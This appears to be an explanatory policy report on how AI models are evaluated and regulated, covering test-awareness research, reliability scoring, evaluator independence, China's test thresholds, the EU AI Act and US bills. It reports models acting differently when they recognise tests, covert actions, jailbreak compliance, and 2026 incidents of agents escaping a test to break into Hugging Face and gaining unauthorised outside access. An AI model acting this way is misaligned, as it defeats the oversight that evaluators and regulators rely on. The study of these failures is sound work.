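To test for loss of control, evaluators put a model in a situation where it could deceive its users or disable its monitoring, and see what it does. This works only if the model would behave the same way in real use, and it may not if it recognises the test. In 2015 regulators discovered that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, but an AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to.

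*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked to judge which were tests. Given one random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for human judges. More recent models are probably better at this.

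Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. That year OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, trained o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Similarly, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

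So a bad result in such a test is more informative than a good one. If a rule put the burden of proof on developers, they would have to show that a model is safe, which is the conclusion these tests can least support.

### Right once, or right every time

Reliability is easier to measure, but the result depends heavily on the choice of score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers put each question to each model six times. From those answers, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

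The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter score, which counts whole families. If a regulator required 90%, 12 of the 18 models would pass on single tries, but only GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4%, would pass on whole families. The regulator's choice of score would matter more than most differences between the models.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, a 97.8% success rate would give it a perfect run of 16 only about 70% of the time. It had perfect runs much more often than that because it tended to fail on the same few questions. Testers can find such errors and warn users about them more easily than intermittent errors.

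The exam is harder for models than everyday use would be, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The human comparison is also limited, because nobody tested people on repeated attempts or on the variants in each question family. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they might well do worse than the best models on the stricter score.

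### Jobs, rights and benefits

Developers test for effects on rights much less often than for hacking. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Only about 8% of developers' release reports covered working conditions at all.

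Some of this gap comes from the method. The reviewers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies nearly always had something to report, whereas a developer got a zero for each subject it left out. The decline over time is harder to attribute to the method. Companies once reported the environmental impact of training fairly regularly, and many later stopped. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business measures, "or if regulation forces us".

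Even this survey left out jobs and inequality, because these depend on how people use a model after release. A test can show that a model handles customer complaints well, but not whether a call centre will dismiss half its staff or answer twice as many calls.

Benefits are hard to measure for the same reason. A tester may need only one successful attack to show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is beneficial requires comparing people who use it with similar people who don't, and waiting for the results. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran this kind of comparison in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, allowing AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved a lot since, so the figure is out of date, but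 the experiment is still a good reason to distrust users' own estimates.

A drug trial covers the disease on the drug's label, but a trial of AI with programmers provides no information about patients or schoolchildren. An official told to weigh benefits against risks would have a measured success rate for hacking but mostly forecasts of the benefits. A cautious official might ignore benefits that nobody had measured, as Peltzman thought the FDA ignored the benefits of drugs that never reached patients. A sympathetic one could let a developer's promise to cure diseases outweigh almost any test result. It would probably be better to require proof only of the benefits a developer relies on, such as better diagnosis in rural clinics, and to check them again after release.

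### Who tests, and who pays

Google's researchers wrote Humanity's First Exam, and a Google model graded the answers. OpenAI's models took the top two places, so the results show no sign of favouritism. But outsiders have more reason to worry when a company tests its own product before selling it.

Hiring an outside tester only partly solves the problem, because an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes this conflict of interest for evaluators that take payment from developers or sell them services. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access to unreleased models.

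External evaluators' access to frontier models varies a great deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "black box" | Send prompts and read the answers, with little background information | A minor update |
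| 2, "grey box" | Also see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it | A big jump in ability |
| 3, "white box" | See all the internal workings, retrain the model, and get comprehensive information | A release decision that depends on the result |

More access helps evaluators find abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It also gives them secrets that a rival or a hacker would want, though Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with controlled connections and confidentiality agreements. Evaluators often get black-box access and little time. AISI and Apollo, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under this scheme, any law that made release depend on outside tests would call for level 3 access, which hardly any evaluators get.

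In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine whole companies, including their security and decision-making. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can trust an audit. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 involves more confidential information and is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now the public has to trust some of what developers say.

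To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also recommend other ways of paying auditors and an official body to audit the auditors. The United States set up such a body for accounting firms in 2002, after Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts. Several of the authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out AI audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. Some American bills would go further and license private evaluators.

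Governments can avoid depending on developers' money by testing models themselves, if they fund the work well enough. The 2026 US federal budget set aside up to about $10 million for the country's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK's AISI had about £66 million a year, roughly eight times as much. Both compete for staff with companies that can pay far more. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

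### AISI loses access for a few weeks

AISI had money and expertise in 2026 but no legal right to see a model before release, so it relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and made the model available only to American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

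*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official giving the reason that "they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that the same administration had asked OpenAI in June to restrict another release.

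On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report that Washington had dropped the request. Over four days starting on 10 November, AISI tried out GPT-6.2 Astra before its public launch, and the institute's findings on Zero Energy came from that early version. It published them on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical", so the British result publicly confirmed that rating but could not give the public a say in the release.

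AISI lost access and later regained it because of decisions by another country's government, though nobody had accused it of testing badly. Public funding protects evaluators from pressure from their customers, but they also need a right of access, and Britain cannot easily enforce one against companies based in California.

### Who should choose the criteria?

Developers mostly choose what to test and how much risk is acceptable, and they also try to influence the laws on both. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies shaping which issues governments consider, 13 described lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 described influence through academic research. The interviews are evidence of what a small sample of well-placed people believe, and would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

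*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues for public money on different grounds. As models improve, easy questions stop distinguishing between them, and only a small number of experts can write harder ones. Suppose a new test would be worth $10 million to regulators, customers and researchers together, but its maker could earn only $1 million from it. The maker will spend at most $1 million, so the test will be worse than the one these groups would together have been willing to pay for. Zero Energy fits this argument because it took five months to build and the models beat it the first time AISI used it.

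Esposito and Zhang want an independent body to keep the test questions secret and publish the procedures, because developers can train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. Secrecy may not always help. When Dave and colleagues simulated a market of developers, evaluators and customers, private tests brought most benchmark scores closer to users' satisfaction but moved a few further away. The simulation can only suggest what might happen. A government that pays for tests may also want particular results, especially if it is trying to attract AI companies or buys a lot from them.

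Public funding does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that government, academia and civil society should help set the thresholds, because the whole public bears the risk. They do not count bodies funded almost entirely by leading developers as independent. Their proposed thresholds cover discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and hacking. Most people cannot judge a hacking test, but they would not need to if experts designed the tests and the public chose which harms count and how much of each to tolerate. Wallach and colleagues' distinction between defining a concept and scoring it supports this division of work.

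In a 2023 experiment with such consultation, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants produced 1,127 statements. Anthropic's researchers turned the popular ones into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. They then trained a small model on the new set. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias.

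Participants widely agreed that a chatbot should give balanced information and be accessible to people with disabilities. They split over whether it should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the researchers left both statements out.

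## China and the European Union, 2023 to 2026: broad public values turned into model tests

In July 2023 China's central government issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which set out the values that chatbots from the country's developers must respect. One of its stated purposes is to protect "the societal public interest". Article 4 gives developers five broad duties. They must uphold the Core Socialist Values (an official list that includes harmony and patriotism), prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and commercial ethics, respect other people's rights, and make their services more transparent, accurate and reliable.

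The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not systems that a company or university uses only internally. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

Article 4 did not specify how many bad answers were too many. TC260, a national standards committee, supplied the numbers in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Most of them reappear in GB/T 45654, a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

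### From five duties to 31 risks

Appendix A of *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) divides the five duties into 31 risks. Developers write their own test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Duty in the 2023 Measures | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Socialist Values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting obscenity | 50 per risk, 400 in all |
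| No discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 per risk, 450 in all |
| Intellectual property and commercial ethics | 5 | Copying protected work, disclosing trade secrets | 20 per risk, 100 in all |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health | 20 per risk, 140 in all |
| Accuracy and reliability | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in services such as medical information | 20 per risk, 40 in all |

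These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so developers decide how to distribute the other 870. They should update the bank at least once a month.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and people check the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Software also checks at least 1,000 answers against the same pass mark. Both checks use the model's output before any filter has changed it. A live service must also screen what users type, which may be why the drafters tolerated bad answers to up to one question in ten.

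Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that a model should refuse, covering the political and discrimination risks. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, geography, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

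Developers also may not train on a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy". People must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of those items must be clean.

### A model that passes and a more cautious one that fails

Suppose two developers test their models with samples of the minimum size.

| Test | Pass mark | First model | Second model |
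|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, checked by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 930 | 985 |
| Clean answers, checked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 941 | 990 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 288 | 299 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 | 12 | 24 |

The first model passes. The second gives far fewer bad answers but fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. A developer has to meet every threshold, so any two officials with these figures would reach the same conclusion.

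The 90% mark, though, applies to the average over all 31 risks, with no minimum score for each. If a developer's bank of 2,000 questions includes only the required 140 about other people's rights, a model could give harmful answers to all 140 and still score about 93% and pass this part, as long as its other answers were clean. A model that gave bad answers to every question about the Core Socialist Values would fail, with a score of 80% at most. The minimum number of questions required on each value therefore partly determines how much that value counts.

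Scores from different developers are also hard to compare because each developer writes its own questions. Each also sets up its own procedure for recognising each risk. Two graders can count bad answers in the same way and still disagree about whether a joke about a Chinese official harms the national image. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the standard sets the categories and the passing score but leaves developers to work out much of the definition that connects them.

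Developers also had a say in the fixed parts. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies could therefore influence the pass marks before anyone applied them, though this does not show that they weakened the standard.

### How filing works

Under the 2024 document, a developer can assess its own model or hire someone else to do it, and it submits the report when it files. If the company does the work itself, the people responsible for the company, for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. The developer may report that its model misses a requirement, provided it explains why and describes a plan to fix it, so missing a pass mark does not automatically end an application.

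Officials then ask questions of their own. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, with many questions about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company consulted its peers, guessed what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that applicants could not fully work out how to pass from the published numbers.

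Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says that provincial and then national officials review filings, and that the wait is usually three to six months. It knows of no publicly disclosed refusals and says officials discuss the gaps in a filing instead of rejecting it. A developer may prefer this to a refusal, but later applicants have no published decisions to learn from, whereas the Federal Radio Commission explained why it had taken John Brinkley's station off the air.

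The process has kept few services out. At the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed national filing and 481 applications had completed local registration, a simpler process for products that call an already filed model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. By the end of October, the totals had risen to 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Products must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, so anyone can check whether a service has one.

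GB/T 45654 is formally a recommended standard. The 90% mark is in its main text, but the refusal rates, which were requirements in 2024, are now in an appendix of reference methods. The filing duty gives these numbers most of their force. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. In July, the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That number covers many kinds of violation, so it is not a count of models that failed the tests. Georgetown University's translators of the standard doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and updating their models so quickly.

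### What the tests reward

To do well on the tests, a developer has to train a model to give politically acceptable answers rather than simply refuse to answer. A model fails the refusal test if it refuses too many questions about China's political system, and it loses marks on content if graders consider its answers subversive. In its 2024 document, TC260 told developers to check what users type in every conversation so as to guide the model towards "positive" content.

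Specialised models can pass more easily by refusing questions outside their field. The developer may leave irrelevant subjects, such as history for a bridge-design assistant, out of the bank of questions the model should answer, but must then put them in the bank it should refuse. Chinese universities have filed specialised models, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineering, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

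Outside tests of DeepSeek's models show a similar emphasis. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects it expected to be censored, and the model refused about 85% of them. That September the American testing body CAISI reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win customers, and it tested downloaded copies without the filters of DeepSeek's own service. But none of the Chinese pass marks for a model's answers measures resistance to jailbreaks, so developers have less reason to work on it than on what officials will test.

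The 2024 document told developers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. But none of the 31 risks specifically covers these abilities, so developers got only a general warning about them, without exact numbers like those for political content.

The best defence of the Chinese tests is that they cover discrimination, privacy and excessive refusals, which Western developers often test less thoroughly or leave out of their reports. A small company can also read the standard and estimate the work required. The main objection is to the values themselves. Citizens cannot freely campaign to remove "harming the national image" from the list, and consistent enforcement makes this kind of censorship more effective.

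### What the EU means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also starts from broad values, but it has no official list of questions or passing score. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model.

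The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, unlike the American definitions of catastrophic risk. To decide which developers have extra duties, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below that threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is an exception. This makes it fairly easy to tell which developers have these duties, but not how safe their models must be.

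Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not specify the tests, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice. It published the Code in July 2025 after consulting more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

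The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. An earlier draft put large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, and several members of the European Parliament objected when the drafters took it off.

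This gave developers a manageable list, but it also made part of the Act's definition depend on their own search for risks. They may not search thoroughly, since Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### How a developer sets its own limit

For each of the four compulsory risks, a signatory defines tiers of increasingly dangerous model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It then tests the model and allows a safety margin for capabilities the tests may have missed and safeguards that may fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

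Suppose two developers measure how often their models break into a simulated company network. One sets its limit at 20% of attempts and the other at 50%. Both subtract ten percentage points as a safety margin, which leaves working limits of 10% and 40%. If each developer's model succeeds 30% of the time, the first developer must add safeguards before release, while the second can go ahead. Both may be following the Code if they can justify their limits.

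So two developers applying the Code separately may judge the same result differently. But an official can check whether each has kept to its own limit, which would improve on the vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed.

Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The model report is normally due by the time the developer releases the model, but the AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Signatories must usually bring in independent evaluators too, although the Code makes exceptions, for example if a developer cannot find qualified ones.

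### What the AI Office can do

The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists the powers that took effect that day. The AI Office can demand documents and information, and can require access to a model to run its own evaluation. The Commission can order a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

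The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

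The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the date for these powers. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the blog TIC's en la Web.

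The first hard case came from that summer's security incidents. In July OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the companies requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

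Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. But according to the Act's introductory text, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. If the exemption applies, the EU will have little control over some of the most dangerous work, which developers do before release.

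Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The Commission had not yet publicly ordered a developer to withdraw a model, so nobody knows how much evidence it would need in practice.

### Fixed numbers or written reasons

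The two regimes give very different answers to the questions that make a standard operational.

| Part | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | Services offered to the public | The model, including what others may build on it |
| Criteria | 31 listed risks | Four listed risks and any others the developer identifies |
| Evidence | The developer's test report and officials' own questions | Tests by the developer and outsiders, and by the AI Office if it steps in |
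| Threshold | 90% clean answers, and refusal rates of 95% and 5% | The developer's own, with reasons |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | On the developer to justify release, then on the Commission to justify intervening |
| Decision-maker | Provincial and national officials | The developer, then the Commission |
| If officials do nothing | The service should stay off the market | The developer can release the model |
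| Review | No appeal procedure in the Measures | EU courts |

The usual criticism of the EU's approach is that companies decide how much risk the public should bear. A developer that sets a strict limit may lose customers to one that sets a loose limit, so competition gives both a reason to do the minimum the AI Office will accept. The main reason for leaving the choice of tests to developers, given by El Filali and Bedar, is that testing methods change quickly and depend on how a system is built, so a detailed rule could soon be obsolete. A regulator that had fixed a hacking test in 2024 would probably now be using one that all leading models pass or all of them fail.

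China avoids some of this problem by requiring monthly updates to the questions while keeping the pass marks. This approach works better for offensive answers than for help with hacking or weapons. Users can complain about a chatbot that gives one insulting answer in ten, and its developer can correct it, but a chatbot that gives one useful answer in ten to people trying to make a biological weapon may already have caused a disaster. A 90% average would be far too lenient for that risk, even though everyone could apply it in the same way. A clear target can also be met without serving its purpose, as when American television stations counted a soap opera towards their target of three hours of children's programmes a week.

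Written reasons could lead to better numerical limits over time. The AI Office receives every signatory's limits, so it can ask why one developer tolerates a success rate that another considers dangerous. If most developers settle on similar tests, the office could make those tests the norm. This work would require experts who can compare long technical reports and repeat some of the tests. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

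## American bills and state laws, 2022 to 2026: from "public interest" to catastrophic risk

American legislators also started from broad public values. In 2022 Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, proposed a Federal Digital Platform Commission, which would have regulated online platforms roughly as the FCC regulated radio. In 2023 he revised the bill to cover AI, including platforms whose content comes mainly from algorithms. His office's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023) describes an agency that would regulate platforms "consistent with the public interest", a phrase also used in broadcasting regulation.

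The bill gave officials more guidance than the Radio Act had. It listed seven purposes, including lower prices, limits on private power over digital infrastructure, a robust marketplace of ideas, and algorithms that are "fair, transparent, and safe". But the commission was to promote all seven "so far as possible", with no ranking. If a platform could make its recommendations safer by suppressing a lot of political argument, one commissioner could have used the list to support the change on grounds of safety, and another could have used it to oppose the change in defense of the marketplace of ideas.

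Bennet left the details to a Code Council, which would draft standards for the commission to accept or reject. Its 18 members would be six platform representatives, six people from public-interest groups and universities, and six technical experts. The council would spend six months to a year on each standard and the commission another 45 to 90 days, so each standard would have taken between about seven and a half and 15 months. If the council decided by simple majority, the platform representatives would have needed the support of only four technical experts to win a vote.

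Neither version of the bill reached a vote in Congress. Later bills and laws covered a much smaller part of the public interest.

### How the states dropped the ban on release

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill prohibited developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

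The word "unreasonable" comes from negligence law, where juries compare the likelihood and size of an accident with the burden of preventing it. Courts could have clarified its meaning over a series of cases, but the first few developers would have had to guess what it meant. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger and that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting.

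New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, in the first version of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and brought the text close to a new California law, SB 53.

| Text | Main duty | Effect on release |
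|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Bans release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Write a safety plan and follow it | Bans release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days | None, once the developer has published a report on the model |
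| RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | Much the same, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it identifies and limits catastrophic risk, and to follow it. An official can enforce this fairly consistently because the company has put the standard in writing. But the law may also encourage companies to promise less, because a developer that follows a lax framework has complied, while one that misses a step in a strict framework can be fined up to $1 million.

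The main argument for disclosure is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write a good ban. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The FDA had similar evidence to draw on when it defined a well-controlled study in 1970, after decades of seeing bad ones.

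Massachusetts may go further. In July 2026, the state senate passed a requirement that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The requirement is part of an economic development bill, and the house version does not include it. The bill will fail if the two chambers do not agree on a text by January 5.

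### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of model behaviour, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

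The definition sets numbers for the size of the harm but not for its likelihood. One official might consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 51 people "material", while another might require a 1 in 100 chance.

The single-incident rule also means that if a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 5,000 people one at a time, the deaths would not count. Neither would lost jobs, discrimination or invasions of privacy, though other laws deal with some of these. Legislators probably had good reasons for a short list, since companies and safety advocates who disagree about much else can agree that a model should not help kill 50 people. But the list prevents an official applying SB 53 from considering these other harms, all of which Bennet's commission could have considered.

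### The FRONTIER Act

Congress's most developed attempt is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

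The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Its duties grow with the developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the time of release.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it has done so.
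- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess AI developers.

The IVO addresses the main weakness of SB 53 by judging whether a company's promises were good enough, whereas the auditor checks whether the company kept them. An IVO must decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

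This brings benefits back into the test, and with them much of the old public-interest standard. The bill limits which harms count but not which benefits. An IVO could count cheaper software, new medicines, or perhaps military advantage over China. The definition also leaves open whose forecast of the benefits the IVO should use.

### A tenfold disagreement

Suppose two IVOs assess the same model and agree about nearly everything. Both expect it to bring $10 billion in benefits over the next year. Both think the only catastrophe worth considering is an engineered disease that would kill 100,000 people and do $1 trillion in economic damage. If they value each life at $10 million, the deaths add $1 trillion, for a total loss of $2 trillion.

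| | First IVO | Second IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated benefits | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Probability in the next year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected loss | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The verdict changes at a probability of 1 in 200, because $10 billion is 1/200 of $2 trillion. The developer needs safeguards that cut the risk by more than half if the second IVO is right, and no safeguards if the first is right.

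It would be very hard to settle which IVO is right. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the first will have given that outcome a 99.9% chance and the second 99%, so neither has much reason to change its estimate. Tests of the model's knowledge of biology would help, but they don't measure how many people would try such an attack, so real disagreements could easily be larger than tenfold.

The definition also leaves out some cheap safeguards. Suppose the first IVO learns of a $10 million filter that would halve the risk and save $1 billion in expected losses. The model passes without the filter, so the developer does not need to install it. A jury applying SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard might well have found that omission unreasonable.

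The verdict also depends on whether the IVO compares a model with its rivals or with nothing, which the bill does not specify. If customers can already get 90% of the benefits from a rival's model, the new one adds only $1 billion in benefits, and even the first IVO should fail it. But if the rival's model would help an attacker just as much, the new one also adds less risk.

### Getting and losing a licence

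The bill leaves the method of assessment largely to the IVOs. An applicant for a licence submits a plan describing the tests and measures it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. A new under secretary of commerce must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation. The under secretary also sets minimum requirements for assessments and rules on conflicts of interest, and can take advice from expert panels.

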